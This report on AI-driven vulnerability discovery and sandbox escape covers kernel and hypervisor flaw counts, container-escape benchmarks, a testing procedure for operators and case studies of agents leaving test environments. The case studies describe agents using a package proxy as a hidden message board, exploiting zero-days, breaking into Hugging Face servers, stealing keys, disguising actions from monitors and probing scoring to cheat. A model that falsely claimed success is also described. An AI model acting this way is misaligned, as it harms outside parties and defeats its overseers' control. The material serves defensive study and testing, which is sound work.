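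Dirty Frag, a second severe Linux vulnerability, followed within two weeks. Ars Technica's *Linux bitten by second severe vulnerability in as many weeks* (2026) reported that it gave containers and untrusted users root on virtually all Linux distributions. Someone had leaked reliable exploit code three days before the article appeared. A third flaw, Fragnesia, also became public that spring. Operators who relied on containers had to deal with all three, and working attacks were already circulating for at least two.

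Kernel developers are also fixing far more vulnerabilities than they used to. For several years they fixed about 500 per release. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* reports roughly 1,200 for version 7.0 and nearly 2,000 for version 7.2, based on a graph by the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman. TechSpot (2026) attributes the rise to AI systems and mentions GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that helped find more than 1,000 critical flaws in open-source projects, including Linux. Models that can search this code therefore don't come only from a couple of American laboratories.

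These counts also allow a check on the earlier estimates. Linux has five or six releases a year, so the old rate was about 2,500 to 3,000 vulnerabilities a year. Multiplying that rate by an average lifetime of 2.1 years (Qu's figure for all bugs) to 4.7 years (the figure for security flaws) gives roughly 5,000 to 14,000 vulnerabilities present at any one time. Many would be minor, since the kernel's developers assign CVE numbers generously. The jump to 2,000 per release suggests even this range was too low.

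### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

In the largest published search, in October 2026, OpenAI ran a system of AI agents over the Linux kernel, using a security model that it released to selected customers in November as GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that the run found and validated 948 flaws that give a local user root access, at a cost of $1.2 million.

*OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) describes how the agents divided the work. Scouts picked out parts of the kernel worth auditing, and analysts read them and flagged suspicious logic. Triage agents then started isolated virtual machines to check whether each bug was real. Other agents tried to gain root with the confirmed bugs and drafted patches for human review.

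The number of flaws fell at each stage. These figures come from Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026):

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the agents analyzed | 2,308 |
| Flaws that they reproduced in a virtual machine | 1,724 |
| Demonstrations that leak information from the kernel | 291 |
| Working root exploits | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 |

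About a quarter of the candidates failed at reproduction, so the raw list contained many false positives. The 948 do not have this problem, because for each one an exploit gained root on a standard Linux distribution with its normal protections switched on. Merging exploits that were variants of the same flaw reduced the count from 1,169 to 948.

Each exploitable flaw cost an average of $1,279 in API charges, from discovery to a draft patch. That figure includes failed candidates but not staff time. Google offered $50,337 for such a flaw in 2021, about 39 times as much. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a bounty also has to cover a specialist's time and the risk of finding nothing, but they still show that a root exploit now costs an attacker much less. An agent trying to escape a container needs only one exploit and can stop searching once it has it.

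OpenAI also examined a sample of 166 exploits and found at least ten techniques that were new to the outside experts it consulted. Monitoring that looks for signs of known attacks could miss some of these. Human researchers reviewed the findings before reporting them, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), and by the end of the ten-day run and analysis the kernel contained fixes for 61 of the flaws.

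### How the yield changed with stronger models

OpenAI had already searched Linux twice that year. The July and October runs used the same system, but the June figures may come from a different one.

| Reported or run | Model | Flaws or exploits giving root | Cost | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 24 exploits | No figure | No figure |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 166 distinct flaws | $513,690 | about $3,090 |
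| October 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | 948 distinct flaws | $1.21 million | $1,279 |

Between July and October, OpenAI spent 2.4 times as much and exploited 5.7 times as many flaws. The number of flaws exploited per dollar more than doubled, even though larger searches usually yield fewer flaws per dollar, because the easy ones are found first, and kernel developers had spent another three months fixing bugs. Most of the gain must therefore have come from the model.

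At least 782 of the October flaws were ones the July run had not exploited. Developers may have introduced a few of them in between, but kernel flaws last so long that most must already have been there in July. The July search therefore exploited at most about 18% of the flaws that the October search could reach. If an operator had fixed everything from July, the kernel would have appeared clean when tested with that model, but the next model could still have exploited many flaws in it. The October search may also have left flaws unexploited, so 948 is best read as a minimum.

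Newer models do not always bring such a jump. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against current, widely used systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that success rates remained low, that GPT-5.5 had already identified the most severe vulnerabilities, and that each success cost about the same as before or slightly more. An operator cannot assume that progress is steady from one version to the next, or that one small gain will be followed by another.

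### From a known flaw to a working exploit

Many bugs have never become attacks because building an exploit used to take more skill than finding the flaw. The ExploitGym benchmark tests exploit-building separately by giving the agent a real, known flaw in each task to turn into an exploit that runs unauthorized code. In its first results, the two best configurations succeeded on 157 and 120 of the 898 tasks, or 17% and 13%.

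Scores have since risen considerably. *Daybreak* (2026), OpenAI's June announcement of security tools, gave 25.95% for GPT-5.5 and 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. In November, OpenAI reported 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber and 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). On all 898 tasks, GPT-6 Cyber's score would mean about 435 working exploits. GPT-5.6 Cyber scored lower than the older GPT-5.5-Cyber had in June. Differences in test conditions, such as the time allowed, may explain this, so only scores from the same announcement are safe to compare.

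Other evidence gives a similar fraction. In OpenAI's Linux run, 55% of the reproduced flaws led to root access, and Mythos Preview exploited more than half of the 40 Linux flaws it had selected. The selection differed in each case, so the similarity may be partly luck. Defenders who assumed that only a few percent of serious kernel bugs were exploitable should now plan for about half.

The improvement has also been sudden. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 built working exploits from a set of Firefox flaws twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it did so 181 times. They had not trained it specifically to write exploits, and they attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

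OpenAI tested how well GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6 Astra, the general model Cyber is based on, find flaws in web applications without access to the source code. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) gives scores of 40.3% for Cyber and 32.0% for Astra, so the general model had about four-fifths of the specialist's success rate. OpenAI put both in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity. The general model's score matters for containment because most models in training are not security products. A package proxy is a web application of this kind, and closed-source products offer little protection if models can find flaws in them without the source.

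### What these flaws mean for a sandbox

In a container, a flaw that gives a local user root usually gives control of the host and every other container on it. In a virtual machine, the same flaw gives control only of the guest's own kernel, so none of OpenAI's 948 flaws is enough by itself to escape a virtual machine.

Root in the guest can still help an attacker, because a program that controls the guest kernel can send the simulated devices input that a normal kernel would never produce. Operators should assume that a capable model can get this far and judge a virtual machine by how well it withstands a hostile guest kernel.

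| Finding | Sandboxes it concerns | What the guest needs |
|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and OpenAI's 948 flaws | Containers on the affected kernel | Access to the affected kernel function, which a filter or a missing module can deny |
| Linux and FreeBSD file-server flaws | Any type | A network path to a machine that runs the file server, such as cluster storage |
| OpenBSD's TCP flaw | Any type | A network path to an OpenBSD machine, which the flaw can only crash |
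| Flaw in the memory-safe monitor | Virtual machines that use that monitor | Enough control of the guest to send the monitor malicious input |

The file-server flaws could matter for containment even though few sandboxes run a file server. A training cluster may well run one elsewhere for shared storage, and every sandbox may be able to reach it.

OpenAI's count also depends on what the test machines could run, and a host stripped of unneeded protocols and drivers would have fewer flaws to exploit. When the fixes are public, an operator can work out how many fewer by checking which changed files went into the host's kernel build or loadable modules.

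### Flaws per line of code

The Linux results may not reliably predict how many flaws a smaller component contains. Linux has about 40 million lines, counting everything in its files, so the 948 flaws that gave root come to about 0.024 per thousand lines and the 1,724 reproduced flaws to about 0.043. At those densities, a monitor of 83,000 lines, roughly the recent size of Firecracker, would contain between two and four flaws.

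This prediction is unreliable, with some errors making it too high and others too low. Much of the kernel consists of drivers that the test machines could not have run. If all the flaws were in, say, 5 million lines that the tests could reach, the flaw densities would be eight times higher and the monitor would contain 16 to 29 flaws. A larger share of a monitor's code handles input from the guest, which also makes the estimate too low.

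On the other side, nearly all of Linux is in C, while Amazon wrote Firecracker in Rust, a memory-safe language. A monitor with a few simple devices also accepts far fewer kinds of request than a kernel with hundreds of system calls. And the two counts would measure different kinds of flaw, so code could have many of one kind and none of the other. The Linux flaws let an ordinary user become root on the same kernel, whereas a flaw in a monitor matters if it lets a guest affect a process on the host.

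The calculation is more useful for showing the effect of size. If flaws occurred independently and at the same density everywhere, a kernel of 40 million lines would almost certainly contain at least one. The 83,000-line monitor would have about a 14% chance of containing none at the lower density and a 3% chance at the higher one. To have at least an even chance, a component would have to be smaller than about 29,000 lines at the lower density, or 16,000 at the higher.

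Small components are also cheaper to search. OpenAI's run cost about three cents per line of the kernel, and at that rate searching the monitor would cost roughly $2,500. The actual cost would be higher, because the scouts skipped much of the kernel and the agents concentrated on the rest. But even at a hundred times that rate, the search would cost about $250,000, a fifth of what OpenAI spent on one pass over Linux.

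## Testing whether a model can break out of a sandbox

An operator can directly test whether a particular model can get out of a particular sandbox by telling the model to escape and recording what it does. The operator can't determine this from the number of flaws in Linux or KVM.

Testers can use this method to measure either the model or the sandbox. To measure a model, they weaken a sandbox on purpose and see whether the model finds and uses the weakness. To measure a sandbox, they copy the one they plan to rely on and have the best available attacker try to break out. An escape shows that the model has the skill in the first case and that the sandbox has a hole in the second. A failure to escape is harder to interpret, because the model may have refused to try, run out of budget, crashed the machine, or missed a flaw that the next model will find.

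### A sandbox inside a sandbox

SandboxEscapeBench tests whether a model can break out of a container. AISI built it with a researcher at the University of Oxford and released it in March 2026. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes its 18 tasks. Each task puts the model in a container with a deliberate weakness and asks it to read a short text, called a flag, from a file on the host. Four tasks involve orchestration software, eight the container runtime and its settings, and six the host's kernel.

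The host in this test is a virtual machine that exists only for the test. If a model escapes the container into this machine, a second barrier still separates it from the computer running the evaluation. AISI hardened this outer barrier, which has no known vulnerabilities.

Under the stated threat model, the AI model has a command line inside the container, root access in most tasks, and a network connection to both the host and the internet. It is told that it is in a container and has to escape, but not what the weakness is. Nobody monitors it, so it doesn't need to hide what it does. Hypervisor escapes, leaks through the hardware and attempts to persuade staff to help are out of scope.

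A trial counts as a success only if the model submits the exact text of the flag. The models' own reports would have been unreliable. For example, DeepSeek-R1 wrongly claimed success in 87% of the failed trials that the team checked, and it submitted an average of 21 wrong flags per trial. The designers wrote a working solution for each task, which confirms that the task is solvable and the test equipment works.

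Even so, models found four routes to the flag that the designers had not intended. Two relied on default login credentials that the designers had left in place in the virtual machine software. The other two used a different kernel flaw from the one under test. The score alone would have counted all four as ordinary successes, but the team found them by reading transcripts of the successful trials, and then closed them.

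SandboxEscapeBench can run its outer virtual machine on several products, including QEMU and KVM. In August 2026 a model escaped from a virtual machine of that type, so anyone who repeats the test now needs a stronger outer layer. A separate physical computer that holds no credentials and does no other work is safer. It should also lack the internet connection that the benchmark allows, because a virtual machine does nothing to contain a model that can already reach the internet.

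### Results on planted flaws

Each model had five trials per task and up to 2.5 million tokens (usually words or parts of words) per trial. One security expert rated each task's difficulty by how long it would take a professional who knew container escapes, and two others checked the ratings. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the models in the original study.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Estimated time for an expert | Typical weakness | Success of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
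|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Under 10 minutes | A container with nearly all of the host's privileges | Nearly every trial |
| 2 | 3 | 10–30 minutes | One excessive permission | Nearly every trial |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | A dangerous permission, or a known flaw in runc or the kernel | 40% |
| 4 | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | A known flaw in Kubernetes | 0% |
| 5 | 3 | 1–2 hours | A known flaw in the kernel or in CRI-O, another container tool | 0% |

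The entries for the two easiest levels follow from the totals. Both models succeeded in about half of all trials, so they must have almost never failed on the six easiest tasks. Smaller models did much worse, with Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeding in 18% of all trials and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B in 16%.

The team then tested four newer models with a limit of 100 million tokens per trial, 40 times the original. Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five trials, including the five hardest, which no earlier model had solved. Marchand and colleagues compare this 100% with 56% for Opus 4.5, released less than five months earlier, though their main results give 49% for Opus 4.5. The comparison exaggerates the improvement because the Opus 4.5 figure is an average over trials, while the Mythos Preview figure counts any task solved at least once. Mythos Preview also had a higher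 token limit.

In the longer trials, models sometimes crashed their own sandbox while trying an exploit and could then do nothing more. This had not happened in the original study. The success rates below assume that each model ran all 90 trials.

| Model | Failed trials | Failures with a crashed sandbox | Success rate | Success rate without the crashed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 | 84% | 100% |
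| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 | 66% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 | 67% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 | 64% | 77% |

The last column somewhat overstates performance, since crashes mostly happened on the harder tasks. But it shows that Mythos Preview never failed when the sandbox didn't crash. The median crash came 11% of the way through the transcript.

Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failed escape because, in a real deployment, it would attract attention and stop the agent. That is reasonable if somebody investigates the crash. But a cluster that restarts crashed sandboxes without alerting anyone gives the agent another attempt, so an operator should treat an unexplained crash as a possible escape attempt.

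All 18 tasks use misconfigurations or flaws that were public before the test. This made it almost inevitable that every successful breakout would exploit a disclosed vulnerability, as AISI reported. The scores therefore measure how well a model exploits documented weaknesses, and some of that skill may be memorization. In one of the unintended escapes, the model's reasoning showed that it was using a published default key from memory. AISI keeps a private set of tasks for its own evaluations, which reduces the problem, but the benchmark still doesn't test whether a model can find new flaws.

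### Reasons for a low score

GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of trials, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. A simpler explanation, based on their transcripts, is that GPT-5.2 often gave up or refused. It stopped before its budget ran out in 92% of its failed trials, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 never stopped early. About 46% of all GPT-5.2 trials contained language that resembled a refusal.

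A model may therefore score low more because it refuses to escape than because it can't, and that refusal offers little protection. A model may decline when someone asks it to escape, yet attack its surroundings when they block another goal, as OpenAI's agent did during the spreadsheet exercise. Developers can test a version of the model that they haven't trained to refuse. Outside testers often can't access such a version, so they should report how often the model gave up.

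The average success rate over many tasks also rose with the token budget, by about the same number of percentage points for each tenfold increase. On a single flaw, however, a model may fail at every budget up to some point and succeed just above it. Most successful trials took fewer than 25 messages, but more than 10% of those by Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 took over 100. Many trials in the original study cost about $1, so a small budget saves little money, and it can cause the test to miss a real ability.

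The team also ran a version in which the instructions named the weakness, which tests whether a model can exploit a flaw without having to find it. With fewer than 100,000 tokens, the hint helped both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 a great deal. With more tokens, it roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. An operator whose host has a published but unpatched flaw should plan around the success rate with hints, since the agent may already know about the flaw.

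### Escapes from an ordinary virtual machine

SandboxEscapeBench excludes hypervisor escapes. The security company Trail of Bits tested one in August 2026, with early access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber. Its paper *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes the target, a QEMU/KVM virtual machine on an engineer's own computer. The computer ran Debian 12, the previous stable version of a Linux distribution whose maintainers put stability ahead of rapid change. The engineer told the model to break out and read a flag file, and strengthened the host after each round.

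| Round | State of the host | Flaws the model used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kernel without the latest updates | Januscape, the flaw in KVM that had become public a few weeks earlier | The host locked up after about an hour |
| 2 | Latest Debian 12 updates | Two in libslirp, a library that gives virtual machines a network connection | Escape |
| 3 | QEMU and libslirp rebuilt from the newest source, with few features | Two in KVM, one in QEMU and one in libslirp | Escape |

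Trail of Bits counts three escapes, but the model completed only two. In the first round, the model built its own exploit for Januscape, but the host crashed when the model tried it. The engineer labeled this "Escape 0" and counted it as a success, confident that the exploit would have worked after some more revision. AISI's rules would have counted it as a failure. The engineer's guess is plausible because the model later escaped twice from a better-defended host, but nobody tested it.

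The second round required only flaws that had already been found. Of the two in libslirp, one had a CVE number, and the library's developers had fixed the other without labeling it a security problem. The engineer, who had never heard of libslirp, had installed every available update, but Debian 12 still shipped a version with both flaws.

In the third round, three of the four flaws were unknown to the software's developers when the model found them. Kernel developers had already fixed the fourth, but the fix had not reached Debian's kernel because nobody had marked it as a security fix. This chain of flaws would not have worked on a host with the newest kernel. The model might have found a replacement, since it had four other flaws it did not use.

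Those unused flaws are useful to a defender because they show that a defense can work without anyone knowing about the flaw in advance. One was in QEMU's display code, which the model could not reach because the virtual machine ran without a display. Another was in the host's printing service, where AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts what each program can access, kept the model away from the files it needed.

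GPT-5.6-Cyber worked for roughly 12 hours with very little guidance. It began with services it could reach over the network, moved on to weaknesses in the processor, and then searched the source code of the kernel, QEMU and their libraries. It dropped each approach that failed and returned to earlier ideas. The engineer mainly restarted the computer when it locked up. If the test had stopped after an hour, it would have recorded one crash and no escape.

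The design has several weaknesses. The engineer used one computer and reports no repeated trials, so the test gives no success rate. The agent started on the host and connected into the virtual machine, because the engineer expected escape attempts to crash the virtual machine. An agent on the host could cheat, and it may learn details of the host that a contained program would have to work out. The engineer accepted this because anyone could check the final exploit for cheating. An agent inside the virtual machine would also have lost its session with each crash, and might not have had anyone to restart the machine.

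The host also ran with some processor protections switched off. This probably mattered little, because the model found attacks on the processor too unreliable and based its escapes on software flaws. These weaknesses don't undermine the main finding that a model could escape a fairly typical virtual machine by using flaws in current software, but they do make it unsafe to infer how often or how quickly this would happen elsewhere.

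The engineer also had the model try to escape from Firecracker. The model did not escape, but it locked up the machine by exploiting flaws in the Linux kernel that the kernel's developers had already fixed. Trail of Bits called Firecracker "obviously a substantially harder target" and added that the model might have succeeded with more time.

### Vercel's challenge

Vercel's $1 million challenge tested a Firecracker sandbox under commercial conditions, with many attackers and real money. It ran from August 18 to September 1, 2026. The rules that Vercel (2026) published treat the customer's program as fully hostile, with root in its container and complete control of the guest kernel. Researchers could attack two boundaries:

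- The compute boundary separates the microVM from its host and from other customers. Breaking it meant reaching the host or another customer's sandbox, or crashing that customer's sandbox.
- The network boundary is a firewall on the host. Breaking it meant reaching a destination that the customer had not allowed, sending data out, or obtaining credentials that the firewall keeps outside the microVM.

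Vercel paid nothing for escapes from the container into the guest, because it does not rely on the container for security. Rewards ranged from $1,000 to $50,000 per report. Researchers had to demonstrate each break on a live sandbox, so flaws found only by reading code did not qualify. This rule excludes false positives, but also weaknesses that nobody managed to exploit within two weeks.

The one critical finding was PwnEscape, the flaw in Linux's network code. Vercel's own account, as reported in The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), separates what the researcher showed on Vercel's service from what he showed in his laboratory:

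| Effect | Where the researcher showed it |
|---|---|
| Reading the host's memory, about 32 bytes at a time and repeatedly | Vercel's live sandboxes |
| Crashing the host and every sandbox on it | His own machines, set up to match Vercel's |
| Running commands on the host as root | His own machines |

The full escape happened only in the laboratory. Vercel said no report in the challenge showed anyone reading a customer's files or secrets. The memory leak on the live service was still serious, because a host's memory can hold passwords and keys.

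The PwnEscape vulnerability was in the host kernel code that handles the guest's network traffic, so replacing the hypervisor would not have helped. A virtual machine's threat model therefore has to include that code. Vercel's chief executive was still calling PwnEscape a KVM flaw on October 3, according to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026). AlmaLinux's *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026) listed versions 8, 9 and 10 of its Linux distribution as affected.

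AI did much of the work. The researcher, Paulos Yibelo, told The Hacker News that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the "primary reasoning engine" in a system that kept track of ideas, failed attempts and results over long sessions. People directed the search, questioned the model's findings and checked them on real kernels. The result is informative about the sandbox, but it does not show what the model could have done alone.

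The network boundary also had flaws. Yibelo mentions a separate report to Vercel in which his team got past the network restrictions. In October, the security startup AIR described a flaw in how Vercel's filter handled digital certificates. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) states that the flaw could let an agent send data outside the approved networks. An agent that does this has escaped without breaking through the hypervisor, so a test that places its only flag on the host's disk would miss the escape.

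A challenge of this kind also doesn't produce a success rate, because it records the reports researchers submit but not the hours they and their models spent on failed attempts.

### How much a failed attempt proves

Before the challenge, Vercel's chief technology officer had run a smaller test of the sandbox using an open-weight model without safeguards. The model mapped the guest kernel, built a virtual machine to try out its ideas and wrote a fuzzer, but it did not escape. Yibelo's team then took three days to find the flaw behind PwnEscape.

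iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reports that researchers later used the same Linux flaw to escape Firecracker as well, after GPT-5.6-Cyber had failed to. Intruder's *CVE-2026-99999* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability tracker, dates the flaw to kernel version 2.6.27, released in 2008. If that is right, the flaw was probably in the host's kernel during the Trail of Bits test, though the machine's network settings may not have exposed it.

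Simple statistics give the same warning. If a model fails in all of *n* independent attempts, the highest success rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

highest plausible success rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Failed attempts, with no success | Highest plausible success rate per attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One failed attempt, such as the one against Firecracker, is very weak evidence that a model cannot escape. A model that would succeed nearly half the time could still fail all five attempts at a task in SandboxEscapeBench. Even a success rate of 0.1% is a problem for a laboratory that runs many agents, because if 1,000 agents each tried to escape once, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded.

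At $1 each, 3,000 attempts are affordable, but a $1 attempt is short, and attempts by the same model are not really independent. If a model cannot correctly analyze some part of the kernel, it may fail there every time, while another model succeeds on its first attempt. More attempts reduce the effect of luck but do not remove a weakness they all share.

A model's failure to escape a sandbox is more informative if testers also measure how often it exploits flaws they have planted. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 50% chance that a sandbox contains a flaw the model could exploit. The operator plants comparable flaws in copies of the sandbox, and the model exploits 40% of them. If the model then fails to escape the real sandbox, the chance that the sandbox contains such a flaw falls only to about 38%. If the model had exploited 90% of the planted flaws, the chance would fall to 9%. The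 true figure would be higher in both cases, because testers mostly plant known flaws, which are easier for a model to exploit than new ones.

### Running a test

These results suggest a procedure for an operator who wants to test a sandbox before relying on it.

1. Write down the threat model. It should state what the agent controls, what it can reach over the network, and whether it can work with other agents. If real workloads have root in the guest or share a package proxy, the test should include both. Place separate flags on the host, in another guest and beyond the network boundary, so that the result shows which barrier failed.
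2. Put the whole test inside a stronger barrier than the one under test, and assume that the model will get through the inner one. Keep real credentials and other people's work away from the machine. Run the agent inside the guest, and keep its notes outside so that it can resume after a crash.
3. Set the budget before starting, in tokens, hours and number of attempts. It should at least match what a real agent could spend. For long training runs, this means many hours and many parallel attempts. Report the success rate at several smaller budgets as well, because a rate that is still rising at the limit means that the limit was too low.
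4. Test known and new flaws separately. Start with the host exactly as it runs in production, since this shows whether its updates are good enough. Then install the newest version of every component, including libraries such as libslirp, and test again. An escape in the first round calls for faster patching. An escape in the second calls for less exposed code or another barrier.
5. Include copies of the sandbox with planted flaws, and check that the model can exploit them within the budget.
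6. Record crashes, refusals and early stops as separate outcomes. Read the transcript of every success to see which component failed, and read some of the failures to see how close the model came.
7. Report new flaws privately to the developers of the affected software, and keep the exploits as tests for later versions. The fix for PwnEscape needs this kind of follow-up, because its author described it as a partial measure and said that a fuller check was still to come.
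8. Repeat the test with each new model and after each major change to the host. OpenAI's October search of Linux exploited hundreds of flaws that its July search had missed. Keep the strongest older models in the test as well. An operator who had replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.2 would have seen the success rate fall by almost half on sandboxes that were no safer than before.

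## Cases in which AI agents left their test environments

The models in the tests above had instructions to break out. AI developers have also reported cases in which agents left a test environment while working on something else. An operator who knows whether a latent flaw, an unpatched flaw or a misconfiguration let the agents out can identify which defense was missing. Some cases involve more than one of these causes.

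### o1 and Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI described an early case, from 2024, in the system card, or safety report, released with its o1 model. The model was given a hacking exercise, but the container it was meant to attack had failed to start. It scanned the test network for the target and found that Docker was accepting commands over the network. The model used Docker to start a new copy of the target that would print the secret text it had to steal. It didn't need a software flaw, because someone had left the service open. OpenAI considered the behavior harmless troubleshooting, but control of Docker can amount to control of the whole machine.

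Anthropic reported a more serious case in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. An early version of the model was in a sandbox that could reach only a few approved services. A simulated user told it to escape and send a message to the researcher running the test. AI Productivity's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Broke Containment and Emailed a Researcher During Testing* recounts that the model built a multi-step exploit, gained general internet access and emailed the researcher, who was in a park. The model also posted details of its exploit on obscure public websites without being asked.

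The model was instructed to escape, so in that respect the case resembles a deliberate test. Anthropic did not name the component that failed, so outsiders can tell only that the network limits failed, not whether the flaw was new, already known or a mistake in the settings.

### OpenAI's package proxy

In 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environments through a service they had permission to use, JFrog's package proxy Artifactory. OpenAI ran its own copy of the software.

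On May 12, an agent that lacked a data file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, using the proxy as a message board. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory, partly with the help of tips from the board, to make it send requests to any internet address they chose.

Agents in other sandboxes went online that day through a web cache, a service that gave some training runs controlled access to web pages. They found six access tokens that users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, had exposed publicly. They used the tokens to set up a relay on Hugging Face's servers that could forward further requests. OpenAI reports no flaw in the cache. The cache apparently let agents change things on outside websites as well as read them, so this route is best classed as a misconfiguration.

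A team at OpenAI noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the security incident in July did not know about the board or understand what it meant.

On June 26, agents found another new flaw, in an old function that renews Artifactory's access tokens. The flaw let them use the credential that many sandboxes shared to gain administrator rights over the proxy. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about network scanning. Staff traced the scanning to an evaluation, and the on-call responders advised that it did not have to stop. The agents continued for another week, until their traffic made Artifactory unavailable on July 4.

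OpenAI then rebuilt the proxy, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the functions it knew were vulnerable. The rebuilt proxy came online early on July 6 and rejected the first attempts to reach outside addresses. About 47 hours later, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw in the same product.

The proxy mattered more to the escape than the sandbox's own isolation did. On July 9, two agents separately gained root on the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. OpenAI does not identify the weakness they used. One of them tried to connect to the internet from the virtual machine, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it, and it got out only by exploiting the Artifactory proxy.

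OpenAI classifies the July flaw as a zero-day, and it was one of several. The software developer Willison (2026) reports that the release notes for a repaired version of Artifactory list eight CVEs credited to OpenAI. OpenAI does not say when any of these flaws was introduced, so their ages cannot be compared with the lifetimes measured for flaws in Linux and QEMU.

Configuration also contributed. Artifactory does not keep its users' activity separate, and OpenAI had connected large numbers of sandboxes to the same copy. An agent could therefore pass what it had learned to agents in other sandboxes, even when it could not reach the internet itself.

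### The break-in at Hugging Face

Once online, the agents looked for material about ExploitGym, the benchmark they were working on, and guessed that Hugging Face might have it. On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. The next day, an agent uploaded a dataset that exploited a flaw to make one of Hugging Face's servers return its own secrets while processing the file. A second flaw then let agents run commands on the servers. OpenAI describes both flaws as zero-days.

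In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on a single worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters. Over the whole attack, they ran code on 41 servers, gained root on at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left online without requiring a login. Modal said its own isolation had not been breached.

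Hugging Face's flaws determined how much harm followed the agents' escape, but they did not help any agent leave its sandbox. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. On July 20, twelve days after its agents regained internet access, OpenAI found that they were connected to the break-in. It made the connection public the next day.

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior. They obtained about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Around 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 joined the attack.

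Many of these agents had a task that nobody could solve. OpenAI later found that its models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these 198 included 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Operators can reduce the pressure to escape by checking that every task has a solution.

OpenAI (2026) first explained the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to steal test solutions. Greenblatt and the METR researchers concluded instead that the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret text that would count as an answer. But they believed that the scoring program would also read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating, though OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

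The message board also let agents work together, which the usual calculations about escape attempts don't account for. At OpenAI, agents continued one another's unfinished work, and hundreds of agents could use a route that one had found. Some risked failing their own task to run an experiment for the group. To keep attempts independent, operators have to prevent sandboxes from communicating, including through services not meant to carry messages.

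The METR investigation covered June 26 to July 13, so it left out the warning signs in May and the attack on OpenAI's own machines on July 19. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, although the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained actions that an agent had successfully disguised, always on a small scale. OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not affect the logs that its graders and monitors use.

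### Root on a worker machine, July 19

In a separate incident six days after the Hugging Face attack ended, agents gained root access to one of OpenAI's worker machines through a flaw in Linux. The cause differed from that of the Hugging Face attack because a fix for the Linux flaw already existed.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-53362* (2026), the official record of the flaw, places it in the kernel's IPv6 networking code. Linux 6.0, released in October 2022, introduced the underlying error, and a later change made it exploitable. An ordinary user on the machine could use the flaw to overwrite kernel memory. Kernel developers published the flaw as resolved on July 4, 2026, 15 days before the agents used it.

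The container the agents escaped belonged to Artifactory and ran on a machine named artifactory-3 in OpenAI's event log. A laboratory that patched the machines running its sandboxes but delayed patching those running shared services would have left this route open. OpenAI afterward required microVMs for all workloads in this research environment. In a microVM, such a flaw gives root access only inside the guest.

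In a separate run that day, agents based on another internal model found a way back into Artifactory that didn't require a new flaw. Earlier agents had stolen the key that the proxy used to sign its access tokens and left a copy in a part of the cache that anyone could read. The key still worked, so the new agents could make themselves administrators.

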